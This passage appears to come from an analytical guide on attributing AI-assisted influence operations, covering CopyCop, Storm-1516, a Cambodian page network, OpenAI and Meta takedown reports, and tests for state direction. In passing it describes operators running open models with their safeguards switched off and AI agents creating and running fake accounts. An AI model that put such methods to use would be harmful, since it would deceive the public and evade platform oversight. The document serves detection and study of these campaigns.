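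Facebook lets readers see a page's former names. The Vietnamese-run pages that Lavigne and colleagues studied changed names in synchronised batches, which unrelated owners would be unlikely to do by chance. But a page's history may come from a previous owner. Michigan Public (2023) quotes Meta's account of a page in a Chinese operation that had posted lingerie advertisements in Chinese, then abruptly switched to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan. Martin reported that Meta thought the operation had probably acquired its pages from spammers, along with fake followers mainly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. If so, the early posts and the followers are evidence about the spammers. The old Russian videos that people found on the YouTube channel of the news site Channel3Now could mislead them in the same way.

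Analysts can easily find near-identical text and overrate it as evidence that accounts are linked. DFRLab compared X posts from 45 campaigns against Armenia, using a method that gives more weight to words found in few other posts. It scored each pair of posts from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (identical) and counted scores above 0.75 as highly similar. Six accounts each posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns.

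DFRLab concedes that its score cannot fully separate coordinated accounts from reporters covering the same event, who also use the same names and phrases. It had machine-translated about a tenth of the messages into English, which tends to make different wordings look alike. Repetition makes coincidence less likely, but people who all copy from one favourite source would produce the same pattern.

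### From CopyCop's websites to a man in Moscow

Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that spreads invented stories, often through staged or AI-generated videos. CopyCop supplies many of the websites that publish these stories. Recorded Future, a security company, treats the two names as synonyms, but VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, considers CopyCop a separate network that serves several Russian operations. Evidence about who runs the websites therefore does not automatically apply to the people who make the videos.

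In a 2025 investigation, Recorded Future used shared servers to link 35 fake American news sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016. The sites were all registered on 29 January 2025. Cloudflare, a service that stands between websites and their visitors, hid where most of them were hosted, but the analysts judged that all 35 were almost certainly on one server. That server also held part of truefact.news, a supposed fact-checking site with versions for different countries. The version for Germany was on a different server, in Russia, which almost certainly also held Dougan's personal projects.

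If the last link to an operator is a shared server, the strength of the evidence depends on how many unrelated parties also used that server. Recorded Future also drew on earlier work, its own and that of several other organisations, which had already connected Dougan with the network. It concluded that he "very likely" operated the sites. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, then reviewed server addresses and registration records for 139 of the French sites. Dougan told NewsGuard, "I've never heard of those sites."

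The websites did not show who was behind Dougan. Recorded Future names Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, but credits those links to the Washington Post and the US Treasury. The New York Times had earlier connected some of the sites to remnants of the Internet Research Agency, citing US officials and researchers at Clemson University. Recorded Future (2024) had found no evidence of that connection.

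DFRLab's Armenian cluster is a weaker case. The most common link between its sites was Fox, a commercial page design that anyone can buy. The closest pair, armeniadaily.am and dailyarmenia.am, were 86.2 per cent similar in page structure, while unrelated sites usually score below 50 per cent. Two Armenian companies, one of them a travel agency, had owned these domains until about 2019. New owners registered them through an intermediary in October and November 2025, so an analyst relying on the old records would have identified the wrong people. DFRLab concluded that the cluster had a common origin but that it could not attribute the sites to Storm-1516 or a named operator from its technical analysis alone.

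### The Cambodian network

In November 2026 the Center for the Study of Organized Hate exposed a network of at least 500 Facebook pages and 39 websites that posed as American news outlets. The pages had a combined 2.8 million followers and claimed to be small newsrooms in Seattle, New York and Washington. They mixed misleading political stories and hostile posts about Muslims and immigrants with celebrity gossip and false reports of deaths. Their targets included the congresswoman Ilhan Omar and Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who has since won a Senate seat.

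Facebook disclosed the administrators' locations for 119 of the pages. Of these, 56 had at least one administrator in Cambodia and 63 had none. The 56 pages are 47 per cent of those with a known location but only 11 per cent of the network. This is good evidence that people in Cambodia helped to run a substantial part of the network, but it does not rule out a manager in another country who hires Cambodian staff.

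The registration records are fewer but more specific. Only eight of the 39 websites had records showing the registrant's location, and all eight listed Siem Reap, a province in north-western Cambodia. The records don't show where the other 31 registrants were. Registrants supply these details themselves and can lie, but someone who wanted to pass for a Seattle newsroom would have little reason to invent an address in Siem Reap. The listed locations also match Facebook's separate data.

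The centre also looked at 29 WordPress sites and found that the people posting on them generally used names typical of speakers of Khmer, Cambodia's main language. Two of the Facebook pages had previously had Khmer names. These names are weak evidence of location on their own, because Khmer speakers also live in other countries and pages change hands. But they make it less likely that foreigners had merely rented an address in Siem Reap.

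The dates fit a recent and rapid expansion. The owners created 242 of the 500 pages in 2026. All 33 domains with a known registration date were registered between December 2025 and October 2026, which includes the American midterm campaign. This timing fits either kind of operator, since propagandists and people who sell advertising next to political news would both want to be ready for the midterms.

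The best evidence of motive is the income. The sites earned money through AdSense, and the Facebook pages used cut-off headlines to make readers click through to them. Death hoaxes and gossip make sense for a business that depends on clicks and are harder to explain as a campaign against Muslims. Still, advertising income does not rule out a client, since an operator can also take a fee. Google has the payment details for the AdSense accounts, which would show who collected the income. The published facts support a profit-driven operation with people in Cambodia, but they do not establish whether one company ran all of it or several groups shared methods and templates.

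Reporters got further with a similar network in Vietnam, identifying a likely operator as well as a country. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) describes a joint investigation by Belgian and Dutch fact-checkers into more than 750 Facebook pages, which published almost a million posts in two years. Many of the pages appeared to belong to a company called BeeUp, whose chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, agreed to an on-camera interview.

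### Country labels

Facebook shows which countries a page's administrators are in, and in November 2025 X began to show on each profile the country where it believes the account is based. These labels can expose someone who claims to be Texan but posts from South Asia, but they can be wrong. X warns that travel can change its label, and so can a VPN, which routes a person's connection through another country. Even an accurate label will make someone who campaigns about their home country from abroad look foreign.

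Even when account labels are accurate, the most common country among an operation's accounts may not be where its operator is. DFRLab used a commercial monitoring tool, separate from X's labels, to locate the accounts behind 15 of the campaigns in a Russian operation against Armenia. More than half of the posts came from accounts with no identifiable country. Of the 224 posts the tool could place, 118 came from the United States, 20 from the United Kingdom and only 4 from Russia.

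One reason an account's location may not reveal the operator's is that operators pay other people to spread their material. VIGINUM reported that Storm-1516 paid social media accounts directly. Researchers at Clemson University had identified a group of commercial marketing accounts, many with signs of links to Nigeria or other African countries, that promoted Storm-1516's stories before Hungary's 2026 election. At least seven of them reappeared in the Armenian data. Even a correct country label on one of those accounts leads only to a hired promoter. Similarly, the scriptwriter in Bangui worked from the Central African Republic for a Russian organisation.

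First impressions of a whole network can also be wrong. Meta initially suspected that 596 Facebook accounts came from China but eventually found links to the Royal Malaysian Police, according to SoyaCincau's *Facebook takes down massive internet troll farm in Malaysia* (2022).

### Reading the generation process from the text

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct how CopyCop produced its articles. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of its websites, covering December 2024 to December 2025, while the sites were already disappearing. For comparison, they used 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the French newspaper group that owns *Ouest-France*.

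The CopyCop articles were vaguer, more opinionated and more negative than the newspaper articles. About 11 per cent of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32 per cent in the newspapers. These differences alone do not show that a machine wrote the texts, because a human propagandist might also quote fewer people and write more negatively.

Leaked instructions were much better evidence. The researchers had an AI model, Qwen3.6, search every article for remarks that a chatbot might have left behind. It flagged 238 articles (9 per cent) on 50 of the 84 sites. In 81, the writer claimed an invented identity, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience. Another 42 contained stray English. The remaining 115 included comments on the task itself, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron.

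One article on the Epstein scandal opened with a complete checklist, generated by the model, covering ten instructions. They included rewriting a source article in French, leaving out the names of other media, condemning Macron and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and praising Vladimir Putin. The checklist marked an instruction about France's economic problems as not applicable, but with a note that some economic criticism had been included anyway.

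The instructions given to the model are stronger evidence for attribution than the slant of the finished article. A content farm may copy a pro-Russian story because it is popular, but an instruction to praise Putin in an article about Epstein shows that the operator wanted the slant in advance. Icard and colleagues infer that CopyCop applied a fixed set of instructions across its output. The full set comes from a single article, though the lower quotation rate and darker tone of other articles are consistent with it. The instructions do not reveal who wrote them or whether anyone paid for them.

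The researchers also found that nearly 10 per cent of the CopyCop articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection. Ordinary publishers reuse text too, and 2.5 per cent of the newspaper articles met the same threshold.

Their last test concerned the model. Recorded Future had concluded that CopyCop probably used versions of Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download, including two that other people had altered to remove the refusals. Icard and colleagues checked this with a method called RAIDAR, which rests on the observation that a language model changes less when it rewrites machine-written text than when it rewrites human text. They had seven models rewrite every article seven times and scored each result:

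similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits / length of the longer text)

A rewrite of a 1,500-character article would score 0.6 if it differed from the original by 600 edits and was not longer than it. All three suspected Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles, as the theory predicts. So did two models nobody had suspected, Mistral and the Mistral-based Zephyr, and Mistral showed the largest gap. Qwen2 showed no significant difference, and Google's Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more.

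The result is consistent with Llama 3 but does not rule out other models. Icard and colleagues suggest that Mistral models may have been involved. The difference between the two collections accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores, so it is detectable across 5,000 articles but would be a poor basis for classifying any one of them. The collections also differ in purpose, style and publisher, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

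The study reports no error rates, including how often either test would wrongly flag a human writer. Nobody checked the leak detector against human judgements, so the 9 per cent is an estimate. An article without a leak may still be machine-written. The checklist is convincing without an error rate, but an analyst would have to invent numbers to put the RAIDAR result into the odds formula.

Even if investigators could identify the model with certainty, they would learn little about who used it. Anyone can download Llama 3, including a ministry's contractor or a student taking a course on making money from Facebook. If one in five operators used it, finding that two sites did would multiply the odds that they share an operator by five at most. Recorded Future also found a login page for chatbot software on one of Dougan's domains, probably for models that he ran himself. The login page is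 more useful evidence than the model's name because it connects the equipment to a person.

### Clues that AI removes and adds

AI has made clumsy grammar, copied text and polish less useful as clues. A model can reword a copied paragraph, so a search for identical sentences will now miss many copies.

AI-made text has characteristic mistakes. DFRLab found fluent Armenian articles with single Russian words left in them, including the verb for "stated" after quotations. Two articles contained the Russian word for "headquarters" with a correct Armenian ending attached. A person who knew enough Armenian to add the ending would presumably know the Armenian word. DFRLab suspects that an automated process produced the articles from Russian text, and it found nothing similar in the mainstream Armenian outlets it checked.

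Such slips need careful interpretation because models sometimes mix languages for reasons unrelated to the operator. One of the Armenian articles also contained fragments of English and Chinese, but few people would conclude that a Chinese team had written it. The Russian is better evidence because the same verb recurred in the same position in several articles on two sites. However, it connects only three sites in the cluster, and a commercial translator could have used a Russian source text as easily as a state could.

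The most useful new evidence is often in the AI company's records, which may show the requests, their language and the accounts that made them. With these records, an analyst can match a generated text to the place where it appeared. gnidaproject recounts in *Disinformation update* how OpenAI connected users who typically wrote requests in Russian with the website and social media accounts of Rybar, a Russian media operation. Some of the same users' output appeared on accounts related to Storm-1516. If an operator runs the model on its own server, as Recorded Future believes CopyCop did, no AI company holds such records.

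## What takedown reports can show and what they leave out

Takedown reports supply much of the public evidence about covert operations, and the organisations that write them work from very different material. An AI company's records, for example, can link a post to the person who requested it, but outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish.

### What each publisher can see

An AI company can read both the requests and the files that users submit. Operators use chatbots for office work as well as propaganda, so the company's records sometimes include progress reports written for a superior. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, describes a Russian operation in Latin America whose staff used ChatGPT to prepare such reports. A progress report may mention a plan, a manager or a client, which a finished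 post almost never does.

But the company loses track of a text once the user copies it, and has to search social media like anyone else to find out where it went. It cannot see requests to other companies' models or what a client pays the operator, and it cannot tell whether a progress report is honest. OpenAI acknowledged this last limit in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, where its main evidence of fraud gangs' income was what the scammers themselves had typed.

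In the same report, OpenAI describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other progress reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI found a hashtag from the Takaichi report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, so the Takaichi campaign almost certainly existed. Its videos on one YouTube channel had at most four views each. The figures for staff and accounts rest mainly on the claims of someone who was reporting the programme's achievements.

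Platforms see logins, advertising payments and contacts between accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers a network in France and Spain that promoted Russian interests to audiences in France and Africa. Meta found that the operators had spent about $21,400 on advertisements, mostly in US dollars, and had used the same advertising material at the same time as known Russian operations. It traced the work to freelancers who were probably acting for Russian individuals. Josh Goldstein of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that Meta's reports "make some of the strongest attributions in the field", according to CSET's *Old Meets New in Online Influence*.

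A platform knows who paid for an advertisement but not who paid the buyer. Meta concluded that an Israeli network of more than 1,200 accounts probably worked for several clients, but did not name any of them. Operators also connect through proxy servers, which hide their location from the platform.

Governments can intercept communications and compel companies to hand over records. Occasionally they publish the evidence in court filings, as the US Justice Department did in 2024 with an affidavit on Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates news sites. More often they announce a conclusion and keep the evidence secret to protect their sources, so readers have to take it on trust. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the United States dismantled much of its capacity to investigate foreign influence, including a State Department centre that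 tracked foreign propaganda. DiResta has a stake in the argument, since she helped run a research partnership that a State Department official has portrayed as a tool of censorship.

Outside researchers have only public traces to work from. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) began with 37 X accounts that a team at Clemson University had noticed. The accounts posted during the same hours through the same unusual version of X, and used stolen or anonymous profile pictures. The wider network timed its posts closely to air strikes on Evin Prison in Iran. Other researchers can check this kind of evidence, but they can't check a company's private logs. Public traces are much stronger evidence that accounts work together than of who employs them.

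These organisations also pass leads to one another. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell", a probable Russian operation aimed at Africa, after a tip from Meta. When two companies report on the same operation, it therefore helps to check whether the second tested the first one's conclusion or assumed it.

### Reading OpenAI's June report

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of banned ChatGPT accounts. The "Data Center Bandwagon" cluster produced posts blaming AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. OpenAI describes the people behind this cluster in six sentences that mix what it observed with what it inferred.

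OpenAI begins its report by stating that it banned a cluster of accounts that "likely originated in China" and had generated content for a covert influence operation. OpenAI can vouch for the ban and the generated content, but it inferred the location and does not explain why it treated the accounts as one cluster.

The next sentence, about requests written in Simplified Chinese for posts in American voices, is almost entirely observation. OpenAI then says the users connected through VPNs because it does not offer its models in China. OpenAI could observe the VPNs, but its explanation assumes that the users were in China, so it isn't further evidence that they were.

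OpenAI makes its attribution in the fourth sentence, judging that the operators were likely part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. The single "likely" covers the team, the company and the clients, although OpenAI may be surer of some of these than of others. OpenAI does not state its evidence there, but the most probable source is the work reports that the users had ChatGPT write and edit, which it describes a few pages later. It does not name the company or province, or mention a contract.

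OpenAI then calls the activity "consistent with" a commercial ecosystem that supports the priorities of the Chinese party-state. This claim draws on background knowledge about China and is much weaker than the sentence before it, because many activities would be consistent with such an ecosystem. The last of the six sentences returns to observation, reporting that the users uploaded a document describing their aims and their plans for running accounts. OpenAI undoubtedly has the document, but the document doesn't show whether the team carried out everything in it.

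None of this proves that a provincial government asked for posts about electricity bills. A contractor might have produced them to impress an existing client or win a new one. The same users also tried to harass Li Ying, a well-known Chinese dissident, which is easier to explain if they had a government client. Based on the published evidence, this was probably a firm for hire with government clients. It is plausible but unproven that the state directed the data-centre posts.

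The "Tech and Tariffs" cluster produced comments and cartoons against American trade policy. OpenAI again observed the use of Simplified Chinese and VPNs. The users asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. They also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and school-bullying incidents. One user described their accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a platform, and told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China.

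OpenAI inferred from the vocabulary that the users resembled people in China's public security system. A police officer might well write such requests, but so might a contractor selling monitoring software to the police. The users had also asked ChatGPT to help design a monitoring system. OpenAI concluded only that the accounts were probably supporting activities aligned with the Communist Party's interests, and said it could not establish the operators' "precise institutional affiliation". The instruction to benefit China is good evidence of what the user wanted, but not of who employed them. Both clusters had ChatGPT edit work reports, but presumably only the first cluster's reports showed what kind of employer it had.

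OpenAI also examined a group of X accounts that falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had to rely on public evidence, as an outside researcher would. It found that the accounts repeatedly reposted accounts from the Tech and Tariffs cluster, and that accounts from both groups once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. OpenAI judged that the two groups were probably one network. That is reasonable, but a hired amplifier could leave the same pattern, as with the accounts that the EEAS found boosting both a Russia-aligned and a China-aligned operation.

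In the introduction, OpenAI drops some of this caution and writes that the cluster "was connected to" the accounts attacking it. People who read only the introduction will see a firmer attribution than the evidence in the body supports. OpenAI also notes that the attacks followed a Communist Party meeting that made AI an industrial priority, and compares them with earlier Chinese campaigns against foreign rare-earth companies. This argument infers responsibility from who stood to benefit, the same kind of reasoning that misled the *Washington Examiner* about Veles.

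### OpenAI's own stake

Some posts in one operation attacked OpenAI by name. The other operation was about data centres, which OpenAI depends on, so the company had a commercial interest in the subject. A few days before OpenAI published its report, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that AI industry lobby groups were blaming China and its proxies for opposition to data centres. The groups admitted that they could not say how many posts came from China.

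TechSpot observed that a sceptic would expect OpenAI to want opposition to data centres to look Chinese. It also objected to OpenAI's wording that the accounts were "claiming" that data centres raised electricity costs, although Bloomberg had found price rises of up to 267 per cent in areas near them.

However, OpenAI's most important finding did not help the industry's case, because the company found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. Most of the Tech and Tariffs posts it identified drew little or no engagement. According to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no signs that the operation had succeeded. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose team tracks such campaigns from outside, told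 NPR, "We haven't found much."

A finding that runs against the publisher's interest deserves more trust than one that serves it. If OpenAI's interest affected the report, it more likely influenced the choice of subject than the finding. OpenAI might not have published a separate report on two clusters with hardly any audience if they had posted about a subject in which it had no stake, such as fishing rights.

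The lobby groups' examples included "Indiana Life", a Facebook page run from Bangladesh that had 44,000 followers and repeatedly warned about data centres. A sister page, "Kansas Life", did the same for Kansas. Nothing Axios published ties either page to China. Both pages look much more like the Sri Lankan pages about British immigration, and "Indiana Life" may well have reached more Americans than the posts OpenAI found.

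### The Rybar “content farm” and the Burke institute

Publishers of takedown reports also use the same words for different things. In its February report, OpenAI called an operation linked to Rybar, the Russian media network, a "content farm". It meant that a few ChatGPT users wrote posts for many other accounts to publish, some of them Rybar's own and some with no declared connection to it, not that the operation was a business funded by advertising. Anyone who counted content farms by searching the reports for that phrase would misclassify this operation as profit-driven.

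Rybar seems to have had commercial plans. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, including running social media accounts and placing paid articles in French-language media. Another request concerned a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals, so they are evidence that Rybar hoped to sell such services, but not that it did.

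The case also came close to an experiment on reach. The user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison supports this, but followers may not explain the whole difference, since the larger account had about 700 times as many followers and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views.

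OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Its website promoted a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good and listed eminent members such as Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles the site linked to these experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

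The banned users had ChatGPT write social media posts advertising the website's articles, but not the articles themselves. OpenAI found the rest of the operation by following the links in the posts. If the operators had written their own posts, OpenAI would have had no records to start from.

OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". In the title, "from Russia" refers to where the operators were, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the Russian government ran the campaign. OpenAI did not identify a client. One operator repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of a dozen Telegram channels, perhaps to brief someone, but nothing published indicates whom. A handful of real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI said it could not determine their relationship to the operators. It rated the operation at the lower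 end of Category Three.

### Quality and reach

A single case cannot show whether AI has made influence operations better. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), tried to answer this by comparing nine documented operations, most of them pro-Russian or pro-Chinese. It found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but the quality stayed low. Typical flaws included broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and watermarks on AI-generated profile pictures. Judging by public engagement figures, the operations reached few real people.

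Conclusions about a campaign's reach depend on the measure used. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, had collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still considered it a failure with real audiences, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. The lack of real comments is good evidence of a passive audience or bought views, but many people watch videos without commenting. They also cite VIGINUM as finding that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility, but the VIGINUM report they link to is about Storm-1516, which the agency treats as a separate operation. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) acknowledges that AI can raise quality as well as quantity, and considers the effect on public opinion an open question.

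In one of the nine cases, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy watched X accounts that used the same methods as "Sneer Review", an operation probably from China that OpenAI had exposed in 2025. The accounts promoted both pro-China and anti-China positions, and also supported Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's ruling party. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that a company was probably serving several clients at once. A single state's propaganda office would be unlikely to post such contradictory messages. A publisher that had seen only the pro-China posts could easily have mistaken the company's work for a state campaign.

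The findings in Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* are different. The company trained machine-learning models to find pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X that were automated or misrepresented who ran them, and compared the results for 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 such accounts for each country every year. Their output fell by half over the period. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russia accounts and doubled among the pro-China ones. The median number of languages among the pro-Russia accounts rose from two to six.

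Most of the accounts got about one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. But an average of 15 pro-Russia accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 reactions per post, some from other fake accounts. In 2026, 72 per cent of these accounts' posts were original, compared with 10 per cent across all the accounts, so a small group wrote much of what the others spread.

Two Six Technologies reports an average precision of 86 per cent (the share of flagged accounts that belong in the category) and an average recall of 83 per cent (the share of all such accounts that the method finds). At these rates, if the models flagged 10,000 accounts, about 1,400 would be wrongly flagged, and the models would miss about 1,760 others that belong in the category. These error rates are tolerable for studying trends but too high for accusing any particular account.

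The Two Six Technologies study may disagree with *Cheap Tricks* mainly because their samples differ. *Cheap Tricks* covers campaigns that had already been exposed, often because of obvious mistakes. Two Six Technologies looked for accounts that lasted, which favours the more careful ones. Its search also left out accounts that posted only about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China. It could therefore have missed accounts like those in the Data Center Bandwagon campaign, which posed as Americans complaining about their electricity bills.

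Two Six Technologies refers in its headline to "Russian and Chinese malign influence actors", but declines in its methodology note to attribute the accounts to either government. It writes that the operators may be a variety of people, acting with or without orders. An account that automatically reposts pro-Russian material because it attracts clicks would meet the definition. The figures therefore describe state-aligned activity and are not a count of what the two governments are running.

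### Operations that never reach a report

An operation appears in a takedown report only if someone detects it on a service they can monitor and decides it is worth writing about. Each of these steps biases what the reports show about operations overall.

Meta argues that its detection methods still work against operations that use AI, because behaviour, technical signs and network analysis exposed all the networks it removed. This shows that the methods catch some operations but not how many they miss, since a network that escaped them would not be among those removed. Meta also found generative AI in every influence network that it disrupted and chose to describe, but the networks it missed or left out may not use it.

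The decision about which takedowns to publish probably matters most for telling states from businesses. Suppose a platform removes 200 content farms and 20 state campaigns in a year. Journalists and officials care more about states, so it publishes accounts of 15 state campaigns and 5 farms. An analyst who uses those reports to set the starting odds for a new case will begin at 3 to 1 in favour of a state, when the odds across everything the platform removed were 10 to 1 against.

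The real ratio is unknown, but Meta's report has the same tendency. It covers covert influence networks in individual case studies, the smallest of which involves 10 accounts and pages. A separate chapter on scams covers a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated engagement bait to find victims for gift-card fraud. The division makes sense for Meta's staff, but a reader interested only in propaganda would miss the larger network.

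OpenAI also favors novel cases when choosing what to report. It called the June operations significant even though they had not shifted opinion, and singled out the Burke institute because it was so elaborately constructed. Anthropic makes similar choices when reporting on state and commercial users of Claude. Dull, repetitive cases, which may well be the majority, are less likely to be reported.

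Operators can also stay out of AI companies' records by running an open, downloadable model themselves, as CopyCop probably did. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times investigation, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had done this with Chinese open models, which they used to build AI agents (programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own). According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. In most cases the operators had switched off the models' safeguards.

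The campaigns were crude, and US intelligence, technology companies and security experts still traced them. They found that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns had state backing and that two Israeli ones came from private companies, as Frenkel and colleagues reported. An operation that uses an open model can therefore still be detected, because its accounts have to log in to a platform. But investigators lose the evidence of instructions and uploaded work reports. If the Data Center Bandwagon team had used a Chinese model on its own machines, a platform might still have spotted the fake Americans, but investigators might never have discovered the provincial government clients. OpenAI did not know why the team had chosen an American model, and found the choice ironic.

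The published case for state backing is weak because the officials spoke anonymously and the article does not give the evidence linking the campaigns to the two governments. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) partly confirms the account of the Iranian campaign. The Times described fake Americans in major cities who tagged journalists and politicians and had nearly 80,000 followers. Three weeks earlier, Axios had described a network that behaved the same way and had about 79,400 followers, so the two are probably the same.

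The sources disagree, though, about how new the Iranian tactics were. The officials described agents handling every stage of a campaign, while Axios thought the tactics were not especially new. Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen attackers use such agents "extensively at scale". This may be because Meta sees the accounts but not the software controlling them, whereas US intelligence may have seen both. The officials may also have exaggerated, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

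One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, was founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. A US security official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. But according to The Jerusalem Post, co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye was doing defensive research and had bought 10,000 existing accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

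It matters whether the agents created the accounts or the company bought them, because automated account creation was a large part of why the campaigns seemed new. Posts on both sides of an election would be consistent with a research test, but equally with a company serving two clients or demonstrating its software to a prospective one. The platforms could check when and how the accounts were opened, but only IntelEye's contracts and bank records would show whether anyone was paying.

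## Testing for state direction when content echoes official narratives

An operator may echo a government's narratives without taking direction from it. Eight tests can help distinguish the two cases. Outsiders can often apply five of them by looking at an operation's income, range of subjects, timing, access to unpublished material and willingness to lose money. The other three usually require evidence from inside the operation about who sets the tasks and receives the reports, who pays, and who employs the staff.

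### Five tests for outsiders

A content farm has to earn money, so its sites and accounts should carry advertising, ask for donations or sell something, whereas a state campaign can run without income. AI has weakened this test because an operator with almost no costs needs very little revenue to keep going. In December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated video in which fake journalists announced a coup in France. It got more than 12 million views, and President Emmanuel Macron publicly regretted that he could not make Facebook remove it. The teenager said he had earned seven euros, according to AFP's *The Burkinabe high school student who angered Macron with his AI video*.

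The teenager said his video, which drew 12 million views but no income, mainly advertised his lessons in making AI videos, which cost about ten euros an hour. An analyst who saw only the views and lack of income might have suspected a sponsor. The teenager also wanted to answer French "lies" about the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, so money was not his only motive. AFP reported that he did not belong to the Burkinabe government's group of online activists.

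Visible income can also mislead, because it may come from a state. The Company, a Russian influence network, paid for articles on the news site Pulse Live Kenya. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026), the site told reporters that it had labelled the articles as paid content, that such clients often came through agencies, and that it did not always know who ultimately funded them. The payments would have looked like ordinary advertising revenue in the site's accounts.

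The range of subjects is a second clue. A content farm posts whatever its audience responds to, so it should cover a mix of subjects such as politics, sport and gossip, while a state campaign should focus on its client's concerns. Anthropic found a Kenyan operator who had Claude write batches of 50 tweets praising the energy minister, then used the same template to promote shops. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement.

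But AI makes filler easy to produce, so a state campaign can mix its message with unrelated content such as football stories. A farm can also specialise in one subject. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes channels that relied on war news, some of which had left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in their video descriptions. It may be more useful to look for popular stories that an operator leaves out. A farm should eventually publish stories that embarrass the government in question if they bring clicks. The absence of such stories is still not conclusive evidence of state direction, since a farm whose followers adore a leader would lose them by attacking him.

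Timing can show whether an operator had advance notice. If posts repeatedly carry a government's line before the government announces it, someone inside the government is probably supplying it. A content farm has to wait for the announcement, but AI now lets it post within minutes, so a fast post is weak evidence of state direction. An early post may be a lucky guess, since it is easy to predict what a government will say on an anniversary.

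A post that appears after an official statement proves even less about whether a state directed it. One Iranian operation in Anthropic's report, a "command room" in a seminary in Mashhad, worked for a state institution but repackaged reports that Iran's security services had already made public, so its posts came after the official statements, as a content farm's would.

Access to unpublished material is stronger evidence of state direction. A state campaign can get draft statements, internal polls and official templates more easily than a content farm can. The operator in Bangui, for example, used original design files to forge papers from the Central African gendarmerie and defence ministry. AI has made convincing letterheads easy to produce, so an analyst should first establish that the material is genuine. Genuine material may still come from a hack or from an official helping a sympathetic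 blogger, and neither amounts to state direction.

Finally, a farm should abandon work that loses money, while a state campaign can continue for as long as the client pays. This test was more reliable when every article needed a human writer, because now even a hobbyist can afford to publish AI articles at a loss. The Bangladeshi operator described earlier had a script that scheduled YouTube uploads at least a month ahead, so such a channel could keep posting after its owner gave up on it.

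Large losses still suggest that a campaign isn't run for profit. The Company paid the Ghanaian site GhanaWeb $700 for a promotional slot that normally cost $250, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia listed Ivory Coast as a “promising country” for influence operations*, a summary of a France 24 investigation. A middleman may have kept the difference, but a business that relied on clicks for income would not pay such prices for long.

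### The Company from inside

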